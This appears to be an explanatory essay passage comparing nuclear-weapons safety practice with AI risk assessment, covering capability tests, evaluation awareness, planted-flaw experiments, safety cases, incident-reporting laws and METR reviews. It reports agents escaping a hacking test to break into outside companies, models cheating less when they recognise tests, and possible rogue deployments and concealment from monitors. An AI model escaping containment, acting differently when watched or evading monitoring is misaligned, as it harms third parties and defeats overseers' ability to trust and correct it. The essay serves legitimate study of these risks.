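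They also do little to settle the argument between Pelopidas and Tertrais. If each of Tertrais's 49 crises and incidents had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be 61 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, it would be 8 percent. The absence of nuclear war is hard to reconcile only with an average risk above about 6 percent per case, and many people would call a 5 percent chance of nuclear war a very close call.

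The list of cases is also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that governments still keep many records secret, so the known close calls are only a lower bound. He recommends comparing these close calls with crises in which leaders never seriously considered using nuclear weapons, to find out why only some crises become close calls.

### The survivorship effect

Some philosophers think even these modest conclusions are too strong. A nuclear war that killed everybody would have left no one to study the record, so anyone who studies it will find no such war, however high the risk was. This bias is called the survivorship effect.

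In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied the argument to events that could destroy the Earth. They argued that the planet's survival for billions of years does not by itself show that such events are rare. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the argument to asteroids and giant volcanoes, and concluded that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the danger.

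Their example is a volcano with a one-in-two chance of erupting in each period, where each eruption has a 90 percent chance of ending human life. In a period that people survive, either there was no eruption (probability 0.5) or there was one that spared them (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The share of survived periods with an eruption is therefore

0.05 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 1/11

The survivors would typically find eruptions in one period out of eleven, when the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

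Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The survivors know how often the volcano erupted, but also that they are still alive after many periods. If the true rate were one in two, the chance of surviving 20 periods would be 0.55²⁰, or about one in 156,000. If it were one in eleven, the chance would be about 18 percent. Survival is strong evidence for the lower rate, and Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the supposed bias, so the observed frequency in a long enough record is a good guide to the true rate.

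He supports this with a thought experiment about a Martian studying Earth's history. She would exist whether or not the volcano had killed everyone on Earth, so survivorship bias doesn't distort her estimate. If she and a person on Earth have the same facts about the eruptions, it is hard to see why their estimates should differ. Survivorship bias does arise when an investigator selects only survivors, for example by asking only hundred-year-olds about their diet. If the investigator had instead picked people at random when they were young and all of them had reached a hundred, their survival would be evidence about the diet.

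A discussion under Eli Rose's 2024 forum post about *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* tested the argument with small numbers. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 50 or 10 percent, and both seem equally likely at first. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls to

0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%

A person would reach the same figure about rain after one dry day. Two rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence both give that figure in this simple case. Another participant found that the theories can differ slightly when there are several inhabited planets (36 against 39 percent in one example). The original argument works only if people compare themselves solely with observers at the same stage of history, an assumption that few people seem to defend.

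Thomas's argument is persuasive, and the survivorship effect should matter even less for nuclear war than for the volcano, because a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to record it. The 81 years therefore count as ordinary evidence, but they are still too short a record to be very informative.

### Estimating the risk anyway

Congress asked for a study of how analysts might estimate the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and the National Academies published the first part in 2023. The committee produced no estimate of its own and found "little direct evidence" for calculating the probability of either. The National Academies listed seven ways a nuclear war might begin, including escalation, accident, unauthorised use and misinformation, and warned that they can combine. A future war might also start for reasons no analyst has considered.

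Expert judgement is often the only source available for the probability of nuclear war, and it varies widely. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, collects individual estimates. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the risk of nuclear escalation in the Cuban crisis might have been as large as one in a hundred. Kennedy, who had attended many of the same meetings, gave a figure more than thirty times higher, though he may have been thinking of any war with the Soviet Union.

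The National Academies concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones, and easier to communicate. An analyst may be able to show that a second, independent sensor would reduce the chance of an accidental launch without knowing whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million a year. The comparison would help a government decide what to fix first, though it would not show whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

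## What AI has in place of catastrophic experience

Developers of artificial intelligence also have to guard against disasters that nobody has lived through. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or an AI agent (a system that can run programs and use websites by itself) might escape its developer's control. Smaller failures happen often enough for developers to learn by trial and error. For catastrophic failures, developers, governments and outside evaluators rely on substitutes for experience, several of which resemble those used for nuclear weapons. Most of the evidence comes from a few American and British organisations, and much of it from companies assessing their own products.

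### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer runs tests to estimate how much the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. These tests resemble nuclear test explosions because specialists provoke dangerous behaviour at a time and place they choose and record what happens.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. Because the model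 was also better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic set a wide safety margin, so Fable's filters block some harmless requests. Warhead designers faced a similar trade-off in the always/never problem. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model performed much like Mythos 5.1 in the biological tests, and Anthropic gave it the same biological safeguards as Fable.

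A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, notes that models now pass nearly all of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before.

Some AI tests have harmed outsiders, as the Castle Bravo nuclear test did. In July 2026 an agent escaped from an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills and spent days breaking into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, according to a Reuters story listed in the AI Incident Database. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agent was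 its own.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off so it can learn what the models can do.

These accidents provided evidence the tests were not designed to collect. Anthropic cited them when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". OpenAI planned stronger network protections, closer monitoring, more alignment training and a central process for responding to incidents.

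### Models that recognise a test

Measuring a warhead does not change how it explodes, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. In that case, good test results would not carry over to real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They then asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A record's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test. From these scores they calculated a measure called AUROC:

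AUROC = chance that a random test record scores higher than a random record of real use (a tie counts as half)

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did best in its family. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is several releases old, so current models can probably do better.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which a tester would not normally do, so they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Some of the variation in scores was unrelated to whether a record came from a test. Which model had produced a real conversation explained about 11 percent of the variation, and judges from every model family found Claude's conversations the most lifelike.

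A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. In November, peralice (2026) examined this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that a model could complete by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, cheated in 34 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

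Even so, the numbers show how recognition can distort a result. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *t* its rate of cheating when it recognises a test, and *u* its rate when it does not. Then

observed rate of cheating = *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

If *t* is 7 percent and *u* is 34 percent, a model that recognised half of its tests would cheat in 20.5 percent of them, and one that recognised nine in ten would cheat in 9.7 percent. A tester who saw this drop might conclude that the model had become more honest, when it had only become better at recognising tests. The true value of *u* could be above 34 percent, since Fable 5.2 may have recognised some of the tests without the added line.

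Anthropic looks for such effects in its own audits by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

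Evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. These findings are reassuring about these models, but peralice's comparison suggests that the behaviour can change between releases.

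At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*). Li and colleagues want developers to publish a recognition score beside every safety test. That would help readers decide how far to trust a good result, but they still would not know how the model behaves in real use.

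### Models with planted flaws

Sandia's engineers burned circuit boards to learn how the boards failed. AI researchers can similarly train a flaw into a model on purpose, then check whether their methods find or suppress it. Because they planted the flaw, they know what it is, which they don't with a model sold to the public.

Tim Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with the problem of test recognition. They wanted a model that behaved differently under test, and chose a harmless difference: whether it added type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data a program handles, to its Python code. The experiment had four steps:

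1. They trained the model on invented documents which described it as using type hints in tests but not in real use, and which named a clue that always meant a test.
2. They trained it further to use type hints in tests, until it behaved as the documents described.
3. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the original model's internal activity on each. The average difference within the pairs gave them a "direction" from test to real use.
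4. They added this direction to the altered model's internal activity while it wrote code in a test.

The model then wrote code as it would for a real user, even though the clue was still in the prompt. The researchers had measured the direction before they planted the flaw, so the method did not depend on knowing about the flaw.

It is less clear how far this carries over to deployed systems. Heidari and colleagues looked for the same direction in six open models that had not been altered in this way. In every model, at least one layer separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.7. But the strength of the signal was only weakly correlated with whether a model would mention being tested, with all correlations below 0.19. Pushing four of the models towards the "test" side could make them mention tests more often, but pushing them the other way did not consistently reduce these mentions,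 which were rare to begin with.

Developers have started to use the method on their own products. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic found it could change safety-relevant behaviour in its models by suppressing signals of this kind. Outside evaluators usually can't repeat this check because it requires access to a model's internal activity.

More basically, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. The plastic on the boards Sandia burned was the same plastic engineers put in warheads, so it would char the same way in a crash. A flaw that researchers train into a model in a few days may differ in internal structure from one that emerges over months of ordinary training, and it may be easier to find. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models and counts the results as evidence against severe hidden misalignment in its real models, but it concludes only that such misalignment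 is "somewhat unlikely".

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The argument for ENDS has the same form, since its evidence for a warhead's safety is the behaviour of the warhead's parts rather than a count of accidents.

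Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed safety cases for current models. Its section on misalignment concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. The argument has eight claims, of which the most important are roughly these:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's checks without leaving evidence.
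- It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that nobody has noticed.
- Misalignment that appears only in some situations could exist, but the expected harm from it is low.
- If a model did start to cause harm, the company would probably stop it before it became catastrophic.
- The company has thought of enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.

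Much depends on the first claim. Anthropic has seen no evidence of severe misalignment and infers that there probably is none, and it expects monitoring to catch harmful actions. A model with strong covert capabilities could defeat both safeguards at once, much as a single fire could have silenced both the radar and the bomber at Thule. If tests and monitoring each failed independently one time in 20, both would fail one time in 400, or 0.25 percent of the time. A one-in-50 chance that the model can evade both would raise that to about 2.3 percent.

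Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger and test recognition more common than it believes, and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow.

For a warhead, engineers can support the corresponding step with physics. The melting point of a weak link, for example, will be the same in the next accident. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a network's internal activity into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally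 accept as conclusive. The direction that Hua and colleagues found can be measured, but nobody has shown that a model with a given reading is unable to deceive its developer.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. A warhead design stays fixed for decades, whereas Anthropic released three new versions of its leading models between September and November 2026.

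Repeated testing can only partly replace experience of catastrophe. As with a strong link, about 3,000 trials of an AI system without a failure would support the conclusion that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. But if the system would misbehave only when it believed the situation was real, and only one test in ten convinced it, just 300 of those trials would be useful. The upper bound on its failure rate would then rise to about one in a hundred.

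Developers can still use something like the isolation in ENDS by running models inside restricted computer systems and guarding the model files. These barriers don't require anyone to understand the network. OpenAI's test in July showed that they can fail. Unlike stray current in a burning aircraft, an agent can search for a way through them.

Writing a safety case has still exposed faults. According to the security blog, Anthropic disclosed that a filter meant to stop misuse had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months, and it therefore revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for revealing problems it could have kept quiet, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

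### Duties to report incidents

The Air Force learned about missiles, and NORAD about its computers, from accident inquiries. California and the European Union now require AI developers to report some accidents, so that governments hear about them even if the developer would rather not disclose them.

California's law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. CalMatters (2025) reports that it protects employees who raise concerns, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death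 or serious injury. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring

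An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anybody may fit none of them. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to the OpenAI incident. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, and state senator Scott Wiener considers that veto a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, the Governor announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

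The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

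Outsiders cannot yet judge what California has learned from the reports, because they are exempt from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A summary could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but an engineer at another company would need to know how each incident happened to prevent similar ones. Neither law requires developers to warn one another. Other developers could learn from the attack on Hugging Face in July because both companies chose to publish accounts of it.

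A developer also cannot report an agent's actions until someone discovers them, as Hugging Face did when it noticed the intrusion in its own systems.

### Outside review

In 1990 the Drell panel found faults that the weapons laboratories and the Pentagon had left unrepaired for years. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has done some of the most detailed comparable work on AI.

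In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of the model's users. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation. The Drell panel had likewise insisted that a good safety record did not make up for a weak safety argument.

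METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. In March, METR had also reviewed two successive drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, so outside criticism appears to have changed the text. Evidence that this criticism changed how Anthropic trained or released the model is harder to find.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security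 measures. Separately, outside reviewers found gaps in one laboratory's monitoring of its internal AI agents in 2026, and the laboratory has since extended that monitoring.

METR had less independence than the Drell panel, which answered to Congress. The four companies could not veto the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. They could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies to keep working. An evaluator that depends on companies for access can find faults in those that let it in, but it cannot examine a company that refuses.

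METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

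## Where the nuclear precedent holds for AI and where it fails

AI developers need substitutes for experience only if some failures would be too severe to learn from. Some researchers expect the first serious failure of a superhuman system to leave no chance to learn from it, while others think smaller failures will give people time to adapt.

### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get one try. They divide AI development into two periods. In the earlier period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing its goals. In the later one, a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks) would succeed if it tried. Adler's review of the book quotes their conclusion that engineers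 can test ideas only in the earlier period, but need them to work "on the first try" in the later one.

Their main reason is that an AI's incentives change at the line. An online discussion, *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces an analogy from the book's supplementary material. Suppose a country tests a potential dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can watch him and throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that can't win has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

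Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching space probes. NASA's engineers knew they could not repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA lost contact and could send no further corrections. In 1993, it lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit, even though the engineers knew the physics, had experience from earlier missions and could test equipment on the ground.

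Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough. The LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability* collects replies to his earlier writing, including one from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects experiments and trial and error to teach people a lot. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that people might catch an AI making a failed attempt and learn from it before the critical try, which he ties to the first moment when AIs could disempower everyone if they tried. Several participants in the discussion concluded that the real disagreement is about how much of what works on weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

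One alignment researcher in the *Non-Review* discussion finds reason for optimism in the many generations of AI that developers will release, each more capable and with more responsibility than the last. People would get no warning only if every generation hid its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thinks that if AI ends in disaster, people will probably have missed many chances to prevent it.

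The force of this reply depends on whether the generations would hide their aims independently. Suppose a dangerous tendency persists through five generations and each has an even chance of revealing it. Then

chance of no warning = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

But if there is also one chance in ten that all five conceal it for the same reason,

chance of no warning = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 13%

Most of the risk then comes from shared concealment. Current models can often recognise tests, so this possibility is hard to dismiss. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the Air Force kept the SRAM-A missile on alert for 16 years after Sandia's engineers first warned about it.

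### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. Two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

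They want many kinds of defence against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected one, reviving an argument Wildavsky made in the 1970s and 1980s. If they are right about the pace, many harms should build up slowly enough for people to notice and respond. They say AI still struggles with open-ended work, and cite a trial in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

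To make their case, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that an AI could become strong enough to defeat everyone, that the methods developers tested on weaker systems would probably fail on it, and that earlier systems would not have given enough warning. The space probes show that careful engineers can fail at something new, but they don't show how likely AI developers are to fail.

Kapoor and colleagues would have to show that slow adoption limits the worst harms as well as the typical ones. A hospital can take years to approve an AI system, but a criminal with access to a model needs no approval. The OpenAI agent that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 didn't need approval either. Resilience could still limit the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic if enough people and institutions survived to respond.

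Neither side has fully proved its case. We can clearly learn by trial and error from many AI failures, but we may not be able to learn that way from the worst ones. Waiting to find out would mean betting that Kapoor and colleagues are right, so the nuclear record matters even to someone who thinks the one-try argument is probably wrong.

### What scholars take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The studies cover the early development of the technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The review's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies are not very similar.

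Some researchers apply nuclear concepts to AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state threatens to sabotage its rivals' AI infrastructure to deter them from seizing a decisive lead. Others look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and an AI treaty that froze one country's lead might fail for the same reason. The plan is also a precedent for ambitious proposals, because great powers seriously discussed giving up national control of a decisive technology.

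Hatz selected studies that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so her sample favours researchers who find the comparison useful. Her review is good evidence of how they use the comparison, but not of whether their proposals would work.

According to Hatz, Toby Ord uses his 2022 history of the bomb's development to argue against putting off AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive. Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, and he expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety research. This counters the hope some people have that a leading developer could keep its methods secret and use its lead to make the system safe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity, while new safety features took much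 longer to reach most American warheads.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks an international regime like the nuclear one might suit AI that meets three conditions:

- It poses serious risks of broad harm.
- People need substantial resources to acquire and use it.
- It depends on physical assets that authorities can monitor and control.

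For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests drawing on the governance of genetic engineering instead. A model that is hard to obtain can become easy to obtain. Training it may take a huge data centre, but once the developer publishes the weights, others can get it without paying for the training. A nuclear-style regime could therefore control who trains the most advanced models, but would have much less control over a model after its release.

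### Many firms instead of a few states

Governments built every nuclear weapon, and nine states hold them all, but companies lead the development of AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

More developers mean more chances for one of them to make a catastrophic mistake. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 2 percent for two developers and 18 percent for twenty (1 − 0.99²⁰). Competition may also raise each developer's risk. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can backfire by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. They found that races between closely matched rivals were especially dangerous.

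Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. The analogy fails after the decision is made, because a president who orders a launch chooses the targets, while a company head who releases a model leaves others to decide how to use it. The harm may come later, from people unknown to the company. Launch controls prevent unauthorised use by restricting who can fire a weapon, but a company that sells a model to the public wants as many users as possible.

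Gibbons also criticises describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on that model to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists. Participants objected that the phrase is misleading because the government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage the problem through secrecy and direct control.

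The Pentagon helped set safety requirements for nuclear weapons that it also wanted ready for war. Private ownership reduces this conflict, because a government has less reason to protect a company than its own weapons program, and courts can make the company pay for harm. That advantage shrinks when the military becomes an important customer. On balance, having many private developers makes catastrophe harder to prevent, because each has to get safety right and none can make the others slow down.

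### Software that people can copy

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because very few materials can fuel a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for one. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, points out in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable that no one can set a comparable limit for computing power. A model's danger depends on its data, design and training methods as well as the computing power used.

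AI models are even harder to control because they can be copied. After the Goldsboro crash, the Air Force could withdraw bombs of that type until it had repaired them. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that wide availability helps make models profitable, so companies may also want theirs to spread.

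When a model runs only on its developer's computers, engineers can correct it once and give every user the new version, whereas technicians had to refit nuclear warheads one by one. But every copy has the same faults, so an undiscovered fault could affect all users at once. Copying makes governance easier while the developer controls the weights, but much harder once someone publishes or steals them.

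### Systems in daily use

Nuclear weapons spend almost all their time in storage or waiting for an order, so engineers had few accidents to study. More than a billion people use AI. If they had a billion conversations a day and a fault appeared in one in a million, developers could find about a thousand examples every day. After changing the model, they could soon see whether the fault had become rarer.

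AI developers can learn from frequent small mistakes, such as false answers, deleted files and unwanted purchases, as aircraft carrier crews learn from theirs. This is the biggest advantage AI governance has over nuclear governance.

Daily use of AI helps less with the worst failures, because a chatbot's ordinary mistakes provide little evidence of what a much stronger system would do if it could defeat its developers. Daily use also gives criminals access to the technology.

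Growing dependence on AI could also make it harder to shut down safely. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1991 without disrupting ordinary life, but shutting down an AI model that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on could itself do serious harm. The alignment researcher in the *Non-Review* discussion expects plenty of warning, but accepts that systems built this deeply into the economy could cause an extinction-level disaster if they all turned malicious at once.

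### Quick repairs and short-lived evidence

AI developers often release models a few months apart, so they can correct a known fault far sooner than the Pentagon did. They don't have to reopen a factory or wait for a replacement missile, and they may be able to try a different training method on the next model. This makes governance easier for faults that appear in ordinary use.

Frequent releases also make safety evidence go out of date, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, for example, reacted quite differently to being told that a task was a test. If a developer releases a model every two months and an outside review takes six, the reviewers will describe a system three releases old.

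Lawmakers and international bodies usually take longer to act than developers take to release a new AI model. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. Hatz reports that several researchers doubt an equivalent agency could keep up with AI. Rapid releases are a disadvantage when understanding a danger takes longer than building the next model.

### No shared demonstration

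After August 1945, nobody could doubt that nuclear weapons worked or that they could destroy a city. AI has caused no comparable event, and experts still disagree about its dangers. This makes it harder to persuade governments to accept expensive precautions. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe first.

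AI may never have a single decisive moment. Panda thinks it could spread gradually through armies and businesses, as electricity and aviation did. AI Frontiers adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. Even a breakthrough might go unrecognised for a while. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about what had caused them, and President Truman appears to have kept doubting that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

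The nuclear case also suggests that demonstrating a technology's danger helps less in governing it than one might expect. Between 1944 and 1951, according to a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that Hatz discusses, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, but the Baruch Plan still failed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature five years later. According to another study in Hatz's review, that treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The lack of a demonstration makes AI harder to govern, but an AI disaster might not bring the great powers to agree either.

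### A system that can act

Unlike a warhead, an AI agent might try to get past its own safeguards, so this is where the comparison with warhead design is weakest. A missile officer is a closer comparison, since officers can have their own motives and deceive their superiors. The armed services screened these officers and made them work in pairs, but pairing AI agents may provide much less protection. If each of two officers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to misuse a weapon, and their motives are independent, the chance that both are willing is one in a million. Two copies of the same model would probably share whatever flaw made one of them willing, so the chance that both are willing could be close to one in a thousand.

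People who work with AI agents need checking too. Panda recommends adapting the military's personnel reliability programme for people who run powerful AI systems, partly because talking to an AI has reportedly changed how some people behaved.

An AI's ability to act may make governance easier in one way. Some researchers hope to use weaker AIs for much of the safety work on stronger ones, whereas no warhead could help inspect other warheads. Developers would still need an independent way to check the weaker AIs. Until they have one, an AI's ability to act makes catastrophe harder to prevent without having experienced one, because it makes the tests that substitute for that experience less reliable.

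### What verification can still teach

Software is easy to hide, so many researchers doubt that inspectors could verify compliance with limits on AI as they do with limits on missiles. Hatz describes a more hopeful 2023 study by Mauricio Baker. After examining successes and failures in nuclear arms control, Baker concluded that the difficulties might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on computer chips and governments developed the verification methods and institutions in advance.

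Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could use them to estimate the largest model a country was able to train:

training operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × time

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 12 days, while one with 1,000 chips would need more than three years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the large sites, as long as they could detect anyone linking many small ones together.

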